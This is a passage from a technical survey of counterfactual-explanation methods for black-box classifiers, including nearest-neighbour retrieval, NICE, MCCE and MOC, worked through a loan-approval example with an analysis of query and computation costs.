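But the guarantee holds only if "unaffected" means that the current model predicts the favourable outcome for that person, not that the historical data records one. The two are easy to confuse because many definitions mention only a different "class". *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021), for instance, defines an unlike neighbour by class(x) ≠ class(x′). The distinction often made no difference in older case-based systems. When a system that copies the outcome of the single nearest case is given a stored case, it finds that case itself and returns its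 recorded outcome (unless an identical case had another outcome). With a separate black-box model, the prediction can differ from the recorded outcome.

Suppose that A defaulted on the loan, while B and C repaid. The files also contain D, with an income of 34, three years of employment and a debt of 22. A previous loan officer approved D, who repaid in full, but the current rule gives D a score of 17 + 6 − 8.8 = 14.2. The definition of a neighbour then determines who the applicant hears about:

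| Eligible neighbours | Nearest | Distance | Current decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the model approves | A | 0.34 | approved |
| People who repaid | D | 0.14 | refused |
| People who repaid and whom the model approves | C | 0.475 | approved |

D's record can't show how to get a loan from this model, because the model refuses D too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) avoids this problem by using the closest training record with a different prediction. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) instead takes the nearest training record whose label differs from the model's prediction for the person. It argues that the result is always realistic, which is reasonable for a real record, but the counterfactual is invalid if the model gives that record the same prediction as the person. DEEL's library also selects neighbours by label.

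Labels and predictions often differ for a large share of records. One of the models that Kavouras and colleagues trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, was right for 68% of test records, so label and prediction differed for about a third of them. On the Adult data, the same type of model was right for 87%. The reference data are often the training data, where disagreement is usually lower because models tend to do better on data they were trained on. But the records closest to a refused person are also the ones the model is most likely to refuse, so searching by label tends to find records that have a favourable label but that the model would refuse. Querying the model on each candidate before returning it would catch every such case.

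The retrieved person must also have the outcome the applicant wants. Wexler and colleagues accept any label other than the applicant's current one, which is enough when there are only two outcomes. But if a lender approves some applications, refuses others and sends the rest to an underwriter, the nearest person to a refused applicant with a different label might only have reached the underwriter. DiCE requires the user to name the desired class when there are more than two. For two-class models, its code predicts whichever class has the higher score, so if the lender approves only applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.8, DiCE could store someone at 0.6 as approved. Dandl and colleagues avoid this by letting users specify an interval of acceptable probabilities.

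The guarantee no longer holds if the model changes. If the lender raises the required score from 20 to 25, A and C no longer qualify, and only B, at 29.5, remains unaffected. The explainer has to query the new model on the stored records before relying on any of them. The software library RobustX includes a retrieval method that tests training records for robustness and looks for the nearest one that passes.

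It also lapses when someone edits the retrieved record. Suppose the applicant can't wait several years for a loan, so the explainer takes A's record and replaces the years of employment with the applicant's two. The edited record scores 21 + 4 − 7.2 = 17.8, a refusal. The same edit lowers B's score to 17.5. Neither edited record belongs to U, and one more query would have revealed the problem. The explainer can instead search only among unaffected people who share the applicant's fixed features. Here that leaves C, who also has two years of employment.

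GLANCE finds counterfactuals for the centre of a cluster of affected people, converts them into actions and applies those actions to other people. The same action may not get everyone approved. The action that takes the applicant to neighbour A adds 12.8 points, but it would bring someone who starts at 5 only up to 17.8, which is too low for approval.

### Requiring a correct prediction

The last row of the table above, in which the neighbour both repaid and has a favourable prediction, follows Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*. Their algorithm starts from a neighbour that the model must have classified correctly. They argue that a correct prediction suggests a region where the model's decisions are better justified. They also expect the neighbour to be more likely to stay valid if another model trained on the same data replaces the current one. The What-If Tool has no such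 requirement and would return A even though A defaulted.

The second argument is stronger. Different models trained on the same records are fitted to the same labels, so a record with a favourable label has a better than average chance of a favourable prediction from each of them. The first argument is weaker because a single outcome is weak evidence about a region. If nine in ten people like A repay, A's default was bad luck and the model was right to approve the loan, yet the requirement excludes A. It would also retain a borrower who happened to repay but belongs to a group that mostly defaults. Checking the outcomes of several surrounding records would be a better test.

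In the loan example, the requirement moves the neighbour from 0.34 to 0.475. Unlike the basic method, it also needs recorded outcomes, and a lender can only learn whether people repay if they are given a loan by someone.

### When no similar person is on file

Retrieval can return only people in the reference data, so the distance depends on how many there are and where they lie. Suppose the lender's records were spread evenly over the permitted ranges of income, years and debt. The nearest approved person would then be, on average, about 0.36 from the applicant with 100 records, 0.27 with 1,000 and 0.24 with 10,000. Retrieval would therefore need about 1,000 records to match the 0.27 that twenty random draws of income gave, because a random draw leaves the applicant's years and debt unchanged, while a stored person has to resemble the applicant in all three features by chance.

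Real records cluster, so this method works better for applicants with common profiles than for those with unusual ones. The clusters may also be far from the decision boundary. If the files come from a branch in a wealthy district, the nearest approved person might earn 60 thousand, like C, and the applicant would conclude that they need a raise of 30 thousand when 18 thousand would be enough. The applicant can't tell from the output whether the decision boundary is that far away or the files just lack a closer approved person.

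The problem gets worse when the model approves few people. If it approves 2% of 500 people on file, every refused applicant gets a neighbour from the same ten records. Retrieving the ten nearest would give all applicants the same list in a different order. This is unhelpful and repeatedly exposes the details of the same few people.

Adding columns increases the distance between people, even if the model ignores those columns. For a feature with evenly spread values, two random people differ by a third of the range on average. Twenty such features would add about 6.7 to the distance to a typical record, with a standard deviation of about 1. The distances to A and B differ by only 0.22, so which of them was nearer would depend almost entirely on columns with no influence on the decision. The effect is weaker when columns are correlated, since people who match on one tend to match on others.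 Random perturbation avoids it by starting from the applicant's own values, so only the features it changes add to the distance.

Requiring a match on fixed features shrinks the pool further. Suppose 700 unaffected people are distributed uniformly at random over the 700 combinations of two sexes, 50 ages and seven regions of birth. Each combination has one person on average, but about 37% will be empty. An applicant with one of those combinations has no exact match on the fixed features, let alone one who is also close on the others. Allowing a few years' difference in age would help, provided the explainer then restores the applicant's real age and queries the model again.

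Such gaps are unlikely to be random in practice. If a model refuses most members of a group, few approved members will be on file, so a refused member's nearest match will be further away or missing. A missing match doesn't prove that the model would refuse everyone with those fixed features. The lender's rule would approve the applicant with an income of 48 even if nobody with that income had ever applied.

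## Starting from a real neighbour and moving back towards the person

The nearest unaffected person is a valid counterfactual but usually a distant one. In the loan example, A is 0.34 away from the applicant, while the closest possible counterfactual is 0.225 away. Still, A's record gives the explainer a point that the model approves, which a random search has to find by trial and error. Several methods start from such a record and use queries to move it closer to the applicant.

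An unedited record has three advantages: the model approves it, each of its values comes from a real person, and so does the whole combination. Once the explainer edits the record, the combination may no longer match any real person. The method determines whether the model is still certain to approve the edited record and whether each value still comes from a real person.

### Searching along the line to the neighbour

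The simplest edit is to move the neighbour's whole record part of the way back towards the affected person. GLANCE has a generator that does this, which Kavouras and colleagues call Nearest Neighbors Scaled. It retrieves the nearest unaffected individuals as before, then samples points on the straight line between the person and a neighbour. If the model classifies any of these points favourably, the generator returns those points instead of the neighbour.

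A point that lies a fraction t of the way from person x to neighbour z is

x(t) = x + t(z − x), with t between 0 and 1.

The score rises from 11 at the applicant to 23.8 at A. It is 11 + 12.8t at a fraction t of the way, so it reaches 20 at t ≈ 0.703. The record there has an income of 38.4, 4.1 years of employment and a debt of 18.6, and its distance from the applicant is 0.703 × 0.34 ≈ 0.24. This distance is close to the optimum, but the record still changes all three features. Every point between the applicant and a neighbour differs from the applicant in all the features that the neighbour does, so this search can't reduce the number of features changed.

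Kavouras and colleagues don't specify how many points to sample. If the explainer tries every tenth of the line, the first approved point is at t = 0.8, a distance of 0.27. Locating the change in decision to within a thousandth of the line's length would take about 1,000 points this way, but bisection needs only ten queries. It starts with the whole line, which the model refuses at one end and approves at the other. The explainer queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have opposite decisions, and repeats. Ten halvings leave an interval of 1/1,024 of the line, and the explainer returns its approved end. This also works when the interface returns only a yes or a no.

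The nearest neighbour may not lead to the nearest crossing. B is further from the applicant than C (0.5625 against 0.475), but the line to B crosses the boundary at 0.27 and the line to C at 0.33. Part of the distance to C is extra debt, which lowers the score. Searching towards several neighbours and comparing the results is therefore worthwhile.

Bisection finds only one crossing, and with a complicated model there may be several. Suppose the model approves records between 0.2 and 0.4 of the way from the person to the neighbour, refuses them up to 0.7, and approves the rest. The first midpoint, 0.5, is a refusal, so bisection discards the half nearer the person and ends at 0.7. Sampling every tenth would have found the earlier stretch, and the explainer can combine the two methods by querying the nine interior tenths and then bisecting between the first approved point and the one before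 it. Seven more queries narrow that gap to less than a thousandth of the line, for a total of 16. This could still miss an approved stretch shorter than a tenth of the line.

Categorical features are more awkward because they have no halfway values. With one-hot encoding, the midpoint between renting and owning a home is a record that is half renter and half owner, which a neural network would score but no applicant could submit. Kavouras and colleagues don't explain how their generator treats categories. One workable rule is to switch all of them to the neighbour's values first and then bisect over the numerical features. If the switch alone flips the decision, the numerical features can stay as they are. Otherwise, the switched record and the neighbour still have opposite decisions, so bisection between them works.

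Rounding to whole numbers causes a smaller problem. The record near A, rounded to an income of 38, four years and a debt of 19, has a score of 19.4, which the lender refuses. The explainer therefore has to query the model again after rounding.

With these precautions, the counterfactual remains valid, because the explainer can always return the neighbour itself. However, its feature values are no longer guaranteed to be real ones. Perhaps nobody on file earns 38.4 thousand, although each number lies between those of two real people.

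### Copying the neighbour's values one at a time

NICE, the algorithm that Brughmans and colleagues proposed, keeps the neighbour's values intact but copies only some of them. In outline:

```
given: person x, model f that returns a score,
       reference data with recorded outcomes

z = nearest unaffected person whose outcome the model got right
c = a copy of x
D = the features in which x and z differ

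repeat:
    for each feature j in D:
        make a copy of c with z's value for j
        query f on it and compute its reward
    c = the copy with the highest reward
    remove the feature just copied from D
until f approves c
return c
```

Suppose A did repay the loan, so NICE can start from A. In the first round, it tries A's values one at a time. An income of 42 and five years of employment each raise the score from 11 to 17, while a debt of 18 raises it to 11.8. None is enough for approval, so NICE keeps one of the two best changes, say income. In the second round, adding A's years of employment gives 21 + 10 − 8 = 23, and the lender approves. The result has an income of 42, five years of employment and the applicant's own debt. It changes two features instead of three, at a distance of 0.30.

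The loop always ends with a valid counterfactual, because if no partial copy works, NICE eventually copies every differing value and arrives at the neighbour, whose prediction is already an approval. If NICE runs out of time or queries, it can also stop early and return the neighbour. SEDC, a related method that Brughmans and colleagues describe, searches in nearly the same way but substitutes each feature's mean or most common value. It isn't guaranteed to find a valid counterfactual, since the prediction for someone who is average in every respect might well be a refusal.

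The reward determines which value NICE copies next. Write s for the model's score, with higher scores better for the applicant, and compare the record before a change (old) with the record after it (new). Brughmans and colleagues offer three versions:

- **Sparsity:** s(new) − s(old). Each step changes exactly one feature, so the largest gain in score should lead to the fewest steps.
- **Proximity:** [s(new) − s(old)] / [d(x, new) − d(x, old)], the gain in score per unit of added distance.
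- **Plausibility:** [s(new) − s(old)] × [e(old) − e(new)], where e is the error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and tries to rebuild it. A large error suggests that the record is unlike the training data.

The sparsity and proximity versions often return the same counterfactual, but choosing the best next step doesn't guarantee the best result. The proximity version is meant to find closer counterfactuals, yet it can return a more distant one than the sparsity version. For example, B's eight years of employment are enough on their own to change the outcome. The sparsity version copies them immediately and stops at a distance of 0.30 with one change. Under the proximity reward, B's income of 35 and eight years of employment tie at 40 points per unit of distance. If NICE copies the income first, the score reaches only 13.5, so it has to copy the years as well and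 ends at a distance of 0.3625 with two changes.

The plausibility reward multiplies the increase in score by the reduction in error, so a change that makes both worse gets a positive reward. A change that raises the score by 0.3 and the error by 0.1 gets a reward of −0.03, while one that lowers the score by 0.1 and raises the error by 0.1 gets +0.01, so NICE would choose the second. This could happen often, since Brughmans and colleagues expect a mixture of two records to have a higher error than either original. Postponing the useful changes means copying more of the neighbour's values, which may partly explain why the results look more plausible. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that this reward behaves differently from the other two, but they still found it useful in their experiments.

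All three rewards rely on scores. If the interface returns only labels, every unsuccessful copy looks the same, and the order of the columns decides which value NICE keeps. With debt as the first column and A as the neighbour, it would copy the debt, then the income, then the years, and return A's whole record. The result would still be valid, but the queries would not have improved on A. Restoring needless changes afterwards, as in random perturbation, would at least remove the change to the debt.

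The result also depends on which neighbour NICE starts from. If A did default, NICE has to start from C. Copying C's income of 60 is enough without copying C's debt, so only one feature changes, but the distance is 0.375. Dandl and colleagues suggest running NICE from the second-nearest neighbour, the third and so on to get more varied counterfactuals. They have already added an option to continue the loop until it reaches the neighbour and return every valid record it finds. If d features differ, this creates (d² + d)/2 records. Starting from A, it creates six, and only the one at 0.30 and A itself are valid.

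The explainer can also combine copying with the line search. It first uses NICE to choose which features to change, then bisects between the applicant and the result. The table gives the distance for each combination, with the number of changed features in brackets. Copying uses the sparsity reward.

| Neighbour | Whole record | Line search | Copying | Copying, then line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
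| A | 0.34 (3) | 0.24 (3) | 0.30 (2) | 0.225 (2) |
| B | 0.5625 (3) | 0.27 (3) | 0.30 (1) | 0.225 (1) |
| C | 0.475 (2) | 0.33 (2) | 0.375 (1) | 0.225 (1) |

The combination reaches the optimum from all three neighbours. Copying leaves the debt unchanged, which helps because changing debt raises the score only half as much per unit of distance as changing the other features. The line search then removes the overshoot. This works perfectly only because the lender's rule is linear and treats income and years alike, but both steps should usually help with other models.

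Without the line search, every value in NICE's result comes from either the applicant or the neighbour. As with random draws, the values may still not fit together. For example, a 22-year-old applicant given B's eight years of employment would have started work at 14.

### Reusing pairs that differ in one or two features

NICE guarantees a valid result but may have to change many features to get one. Keane and Smyth, in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, made the opposite choice and limited a counterfactual to two feature changes. Their running example is an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. If a man has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach, a good counterfactual is the same man drinking the same amount over an hour and a half, while a bad one is a woman who drank slightly more over three hours after a full meal.

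Good counterfactuals were rare in the 20 datasets examined. In 17 of them, the share of pairs from different classes that differed in at most two features rounded to zero. The highest share was 1.5%, in the alcohol data. In the German Credit data, 99.9% of about 177,000 pairs differed in more than four features.

These figures make retrieval look worse than it is because they count pairs rather than individuals. Suppose a lender has refused 500 people and approved 500, and each refused person has exactly one approved neighbour who differs in at most two features. Only 0.2% of the pairs would qualify, but every refused person would have a good counterfactual. The count also required exact matches, so incomes of £30,000 and £30,010 counted as different. When Keane and Smyth counted individual cases and ignored small numerical differences, just over 20% of cases in a dataset on abalone shellfish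 had a good counterfactual, as did 4% in a dataset on liver disorders. These shares are still far too low for retrieval alone to serve most people.

Their method reuses the good pairs that do exist:

1. Find all pairs of people from different classes who differ in at most two features, allowing for small numerical differences.
2. Among these pairs, find the one whose member in the applicant's class is most similar to the applicant.
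3. Copy the values that distinguish the pair from the other member to the applicant's record, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Query the model. If the decision flips, return the record.
5. If it doesn't, keep the same features but try the values of the applicant's nearest neighbours in the desired class, one neighbour at a time, until the decision flips or there are none left.

Suppose the lender's files also contain E and F, who both have four years of employment and a debt of 24. E earns 33 and scores 14.9, while F earns 46 and scores 21.4. Because they differ only in income, the method changes only the applicant's income. Copying F's income gives the applicant a score of 23 + 4 − 8 = 19, just short of approval. The method then tries the incomes of the nearest approved people. A's 42 isn't enough either, but C's 60 is, so the result is a single change at a distance of 0.375.

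Across five datasets, an average of about 11% of cases already had a good counterfactual. Copying from the most similar pair raised this to just over 40%, and trying other neighbours' values raised it to just under 94%. In a dataset of 6,400 wines, 559 of these reusable cases could explain almost 90% of the wines, compared with 6% before. The new counterfactuals were on average about 10% further away than the naturally occurring ones, but this comparison favours the natural ones because they exist only for the easiest 11% of cases.

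As in NICE, the values come from real people. Validity is no longer certain, since the remaining 6% or so of cases got no good counterfactual. The method would fail for anyone who needed to change three features, whereas NICE would return a longer explanation. Keane and Smyth base the limit of two features on research into how people learn categories, and they acknowledge that nobody had tested the preference for short counterfactuals in explanations of AI.

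### Sampling from a model of the data

The methods so far take their values from one neighbour or a few. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) instead builds a model of the reference data, draws many artificial people from it, all with the applicant's fixed features, and keeps the best one.

**Fit.** Put the changeable features in some order, X₁ to X_q. Let F be the fixed features and Y′ the black-box model's decision. The joint distribution then splits into a chain:

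p(X₁, …, X_q | F, Y′) = p(X₁ | F, Y′) × p(X₂ | F, Y′, X₁) × … × p(X_q | F, Y′, X₁, …, X_q₋₁).

MCCE estimates the links of this chain with decision trees. Each tree sorts the training records into small groups, called leaves, using the fixed features, the decision and the features earlier in the order.

To generate samples, the method makes K copies of the applicant's fixed features and sets the decision to "approved". For each copy, it follows the first tree to a leaf, picks one of the training records there at random and copies its value. It then follows the second tree, using the value just drawn, and continues until the record is complete.

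The filtering step queries the black-box model and discards the samples the model rejects. From the rest, it keeps those that change the fewest features and returns the one with the smallest Gower distance from the person.

In the loan example, suppose the applicant is 24 and age is fixed. The first tree might lead to a leaf of young approved people, from which the explainer draws five years of employment. It then uses the second tree to draw an income from approved people of similar age and years of employment, and the third tree to draw a debt in the same way. If the first draw had been one year, the second tree would probably have led to higher incomes, because someone employed so briefly needs a high income to get approved. The trees learn such connections from the data, while NICE does not account for them when it mixes two people's values.

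Suppose three of the samples are:

| Income | Years employed | Debt | Score | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 20 | 24.5 | 0.34 | 2 |
| 38 | 5 | 18 | 21.8 | 0.29 | 3 |
| 38 | 5 | 26 | 18.6 | 0.37 | 3 |

The filter discards the third sample because the lender refuses it. It then chooses the first over the second, although the second is closer, because changing fewer features takes priority over distance. The first sample changes only two features because its debt equals the applicant's. Exact matches like this are common for categorical features but rare for finely measured numbers. In the experiments, MCCE changed an average of 2.7 features in the Adult data, which has many categorical features, but 12.7 of 23 in a credit dataset from FICO that is almost entirely numerical.

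Drawing more samples produces counterfactuals closer to the person, but the gains shrink. For 1,000 people in the Adult data, ten samples each produced a valid counterfactual for all but one person, largely because the trees already take the desired decision into account. The average number of changed features fell from 4.0 with ten samples to 2.7 with 1,000 and 2.4 with 25,000. The average distance, summed over features, fell from 1.59 to 0.56 and then to 0.41.

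In an earlier version of the method, Redelmeier and colleagues also applied the filter to the real records. On the Adult data, the best real record differed from the person in 3.4 features on average, compared with 2.3 for the best of 50,000 samples. There were almost as many real records as samples, but every sample matched the person's age and sex, and most real records did not.

To test whether the samples were realistic, Redelmeier and colleagues trained a classifier to tell them from real records. It was right between 56% and 63% of the time on four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the samples as a whole are realistic, but weaker evidence for the counterfactuals, because the filter picks unusual samples that are as close as possible to someone the model refused. For one 20-year-old in the Adult data, MCCE returned a counterfactual with capital gains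 of $34,095 instead of none. It also changed the census weight, an estimate of how many people the record represents, which nobody can change about themselves. Age and sex stayed the same because Redelmeier and colleagues had listed them as fixed, but they had not listed the weight.

Each value that MCCE samples comes from a real record, but the complete combination rarely does. Any counterfactual that passes the filter is valid, but the method can't guarantee that one will pass. Adding the nearest unaffected individual with the same fixed features to the samples would provide this guarantee, if the data contains such an individual.

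### Evolving a population that starts with real records

MCCE draws all its samples before comparing them, so the results from one sample don't influence the next. MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), a method from 2020, does use earlier results, through an evolutionary search that tries to improve a population of candidate records over many generations. Dandl and colleagues describe a recent implementation that minimises four quantities at once: the gap between the prediction and the desired range, the Gower distance from the person, the number of changed features and the distance from the nearest real records.

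MOC compares candidates on each of these measures separately rather than combining them into a single score. It looks for candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. In each generation, MOC mixes the features of existing candidates, randomly changes some values, and resets some features to the person's own values to keep the explanation short. It favours candidates that few others dominate and that differ from the rest. The search stops after a set number of generations or when the population as a whole stops improving, and MOC returns every undominated candidate it has found.

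The initial population can be random, which makes MOC a more sophisticated form of random perturbation. The hybrid version starts with real records that no other real record dominates and resets some of their features, chosen at random, to the person's own values. In the loan example, A and C would qualify, since A is closer and C changes fewer features. B would not, because A is closer and changes no more features than B does. Resetting C's debt leaves the income of 60 as the only change. A random change might lower that income to 50, giving a record that still scores 21 and is only 0.25 from the applicant. NICE could not have found that record from C, because it never changes the values it copies.

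Dandl and colleagues demonstrate MOC on a bank customer from the German Credit data, to whom the model gives a 38% chance of being a good credit risk. They look for changes that would raise this to at least 60% while keeping age and length of employment fixed. One suggestion reduces the loan from 12,680 to 7,460, and another reduces it to 6,435. The larger reduction is further from the customer's own application but closer to real records, so neither suggestion dominates the other, and MOC returns both for someone to choose between.

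MOC returned 53 counterfactuals in this example, but only 22 reached the target of 60%. A candidate that misses the target can still be undominated, for instance because it is closer to the customer than any valid one. The software can remove the invalid candidates, but in an unlucky run there might be no valid ones left.

Starting from real records could prevent this. If the initial population contained one unaffected person's unaltered record, MOC would be certain to return a valid candidate, because only another valid candidate can dominate a valid one. But the random resets can turn an approved record into a refused one before the search begins, which removes that certainty. The random changes to numerical features can also produce values that nobody on file has.

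## Queries, running time and memory

Some of the work happens once, such as running the model over the reference data, and some happens again for every person, so the same method requires different amounts of work for a lender that explains one refusal a month and a credit bureau that explains thousands a day. Queries also differ from computation on the explainer's own machine because another company may charge for them, limit them or answer them slowly. Below, d is the number of features and n is the number of records in the reference data.

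### Waiting for a valid draw

If each random draw is valid with probability p, the search needs 1/p queries on average. Many searches take much longer than that. N draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so a 95% chance of at least one success requires

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 0.01 the average is 100 queries, but the explainer has to allow 299 to be 95% sure.

In the loan example, 65% of random incomes are high enough, and three draws give a 96% chance of success. The probability falls quickly when several features have to change together. Suppose s particular features out of d must change, and a random value for each is good enough with probability q. A search that picks s features at random and redraws them succeeds with probability

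p = qˢ / C(d, s),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With 20 features and q = 0.1, the average wait is 200 queries if one feature has to change, 19,000 if two do and 1.14 million if three do. With 40 features, the first wait doubles, the second roughly quadruples and the third is nearly nine times as long. This is a pessimistic case, since only one set of features works. Most models offer several routes to approval, which raises p.

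Permutation importance can remove the factor C(d, s), but it requires a one-off set of queries. The explainer queries m records unshuffled and again after every shuffle, which takes m(1 + Rd) queries with R shuffles per feature. For 1,000 records, 20 features and five shuffles per feature, that is 101,000 queries. If the ranking identifies the features that have to change, the total number of queries saved exceeds this with the first explanation when three features have to change, with the sixth when two do, and with the 532nd when only one does.

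Software that works in fixed batches can use far more queries than these averages. DiCE's random option submits 1,000 copies per round and runs at least two rounds, so it makes at least 2,000 queries even for the loan applicant. In a hard case with 20 changeable features, it can make 20,000.

### The price of a closer counterfactual

Finding a counterfactual close to the optimal distance takes more draws than finding a valid one, and the gap widens with each feature that the search redraws. If the explainer redraws only income, each draw has a 0.01 chance of landing within 0.01 of the optimal distance, so it needs 100 draws on average. If it redraws income and debt together, both values must land near the right place in the same draw. The chance of landing within a small margin e of the optimal distance is then (4/3)e², so the explainer needs 7,500 draws on average when e = 0.01. Halving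 the margin doubles the number of draws for income alone and quadruples it for income and debt together. With k redrawn features and a single closest counterfactual, halving the margin multiplies the number of draws by about 2ᵏ.

Drawing more random samples is therefore a poor way to find a closer counterfactual. An explainer that has found a valid income of 74 can repeatedly halve the interval between 30 and 74 and get within 0.01 of the optimum in six queries.

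### Labelling and searching the reference data

Retrieval needs one query per record, n in total, to find out who is unaffected. It needs none if the lender has logged the current model's predictions, but logs from an earlier model can't be used. Each explanation then takes no further queries. The explainer compares the person with every unaffected record on each of the d features, which takes at most about n × d operations. For 10,000 records with 20 features, that is 200,000 operations, which an ordinary computer finishes in a small fraction of a second.

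The GLANCE and DiCE generators label the whole table first, but the explainer can avoid this. It can sort the records by distance from the applicant, which requires no queries, then query them from the nearest outwards until the model approves one. If records were spread evenly in the loan example, this would take about 22 queries on average with 1,000 records on file and about 160 with 10,000. The answers can be reused for the next applicant. The saving shrinks if approvals are rare or the applicant is far from the decision boundary, because more refused people are then closer than the first approved one.

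A KD-tree reduces the number of distance calculations but not the number of queries. The search can skip a block of records if even the block's nearest edge is further away than the best record found so far. With three features and 10,000 records, this rules out nearly all the records.

With 20 features, the tree rules out very few records. Each level of the tree halves the blocks on one feature, and 10,000 records allow at most 14 levels, so every block covers the full range of at least six features. If all the features are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the nearest record is nearly 3 away from a typical person under the summed distance, while the edge of a typical block is about 1.75 away. Most blocks could therefore contain a closer record, so the search has to open them. As a rough rule, the tree is worth building when n is much larger than 2ᵈ, which is about 1,000 for ten features and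 a million for 20.

The same geometry limits how close the neighbours are. If n records are spread evenly in d directions, the number within distance r of a person grows as rᵈ. The distance to the nearest record therefore shrinks only as n^(−1/d), and halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many records. An affected person starts some distance from the favourable region, so for them the rule applies only to how much farther away the nearest unaffected record is than the closest possible counterfactual.

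Under the loan rule, the excess falls from about 0.135 with 100 records to 0.045 with 1,000, so halving it takes about four times as many records, compared with the eight times that three features would suggest. Fewer are needed because any mixture of extra income and extra years is equally good under this rule, so a record can be near any point on a line of closest counterfactuals. Correlated columns also reduce the number of records needed, because 20 columns that mostly reflect three underlying traits behave more like three features than 20.

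Memory is rarely an obstacle. At eight bytes per number, 10,000 records with 20 columns take up 1.6 megabytes, and a million records with 100 columns take up 800 megabytes. One-hot encoding increases the total because it turns the eight categorical features in the Adult data into about 100 columns. Random perturbation needs to store only the permitted values, the current batch and the closest valid candidates found so far. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) saves memory in a similar way with a method that edits a whole group of records at once. It tests the candidate groups one by one and keeps only the best.

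### The break-even point

Suppose retrieval labels 10,000 records, using one query each, and each random search takes 300 queries. Random search has used 9,900 queries after 33 explanations and 10,200 after 34, so retrieval uses fewer queries in total from the 34th explanation on. In general, the two methods use the same number of queries when the number of explanations equals the number of records divided by the number of queries per search.

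The result is sensitive to both numbers. Compared with DiCE's minimum of 2,000 queries, retrieval reaches the same query total after five explanations. Compared with 20 income draws per applicant, which are enough for the simple loan rule, it reaches the same total after 500 explanations. If the lender has logged its predictions, retrieval uses fewer queries from the first explanation. If the lender retrains the model every three months and explains only ten refusals between retrainings, full labelling never saves queries, because each new model requires new labels. Labelling outwards from each applicant would suit that lender better.

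The two results usually aren't equally good, and counting queries this way ignores the difference. The explainer may want to use more queries to move the neighbour closer to the applicant.

### From NICE to a full grid

NICE, which copies a neighbour's values one at a time, tries every remaining feature in each round. If d features differ and it has to copy them all, it makes

d + (d − 1) + … + 1 = d(d + 1)/2

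queries, or 210 for 20 features. If three copies are enough, it makes 20 + 19 + 18 = 57. With that cost added to the 10,000 labels, NICE overtakes the 300-query random search at the 42nd explanation.

Brughmans and colleagues give the worst-case running time as O(f(x)·m² + k·m), where f(x) is the time for one prediction, m the number of features and k the number of records. The second term is the time taken to search for the neighbour. Their proximity version adds an m³ term because it recalculates the whole distance for every copy. The explainer could avoid this extra term by updating the distance, since each copy changes only one feature. The plausibility version also runs an autoencoder on every copy, which takes time but no queries to the lender's model.

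Brute-force grid search is at the other extreme. It tries every combination of a fixed list of values, so it can establish that no counterfactual exists on the grid, which random search can't do. Guidotti gives its complexity as O(C(m, m′)·m·r), where m′ is the largest number of features to change at once and r the number of values to test. This formula grows only in proportion to r, which seems too low. Changing three features jointly, with ten alternative values each, gives 10³ combinations for every choice of three features. The number of queries for up to s changes is

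Σⱼ C(d, j) rʲ, for j from 1 to s,

and allowing all d features to change gives (r + 1)ᵈ − 1. For 20 features with ten alternative values each, the complete grid has 6.7 × 10²⁰ points, and at a million queries a second it would take about 21 million years.

The number of features affects the methods very differently:

| Features | Random search, two must change | NICE, worst case | Complete grid | Growth in records to halve the excess |
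|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 15 | 161,050 | 32 times |
| 10 | 4,500 | 55 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 19,000 | 210 | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | about a million times |
| 50 | 122,500 | 1,275 | 1.2 × 10⁵² | about 10¹⁵ times |

The random-search column gives the average number of tries needed when one particular pair of features has to change and each new value has a one in ten chance of being good enough. NICE's query count grows slowly, but NICE starts from a neighbour, so the last column applies to that starting point. A distant neighbour affects NICE less than it affects plain retrieval, because NICE copies only some of the neighbour's values.

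### Measured query counts

Guerrero and Rojas counted queries directly. They trained random forests on eight datasets, chose two records from each dataset and explained each record 100 times with four methods. Their own method, ACE, first labels 15 or 30 points. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the prediction at untested points and how uncertain each estimate is. ACE uses this model to choose each further query. BayCon also uses a stand-in model to decide where to look. MOC is the evolutionary search, and Growing Spheres is the search through expanding shells. The ranges below are for the average number of queries per explanation.

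| Method | Numerical datasets | Categorical and mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 54–78 | 54–68 |
| BayCon | 772–3,715 | 822–1,526 |
| MOC | 372–2,269 | 220–1,739 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,083–139,093 | 1,005–1,000,001 |

A low query count doesn't always mean a method is efficient. MOC's 220 queries were on the Nursery data, where it found no valid counterfactuals. The million queries were for a tic-tac-toe board on which Growing Spheres failed in all 100 runs. That algorithm was designed for numerical features, so its results on boards and categorical data are weak evidence about random search in general.

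Its counts on numerical data are more informative, and they show that undirected sampling can need many queries. For one record in the Diabetes data, Growing Spheres used about 28,000 queries and ACE used 71. Growing Spheres did find a much closer counterfactual, at a distance of 5.5 instead of 34, but these distances mix features with different units. When Guerrero and Rojas explained 100 different Diabetes records and scaled each feature by its standard deviation, Growing Spheres used about 380 times as many queries as ACE and found counterfactuals that were further away, at 3.2 against 2.5.

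The experiment doesn't include DiCE's random option or plain retrieval. DiCE would need at least 2,000 queries, which is near the top of MOC's range, and retrieval would need no queries if the predictions were already logged.

Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, query the black box in advance to train a stand-in model that imitates it in the regions where counterfactuals are likely to end up. A second network learns from the stand-in to produce counterfactuals. After that, each explanation needs only one query, to check the result. The paper reports fewer queries than two competing methods, but only in a chart with a logarithmic scale, so exact totals are hard to recover. It also counts each call to the black box as one query, so the total is lower than the number of records submitted if calls contain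 batches. The black box in these experiments is a group of seven models, so a paid interface might charge for seven predictions each time.

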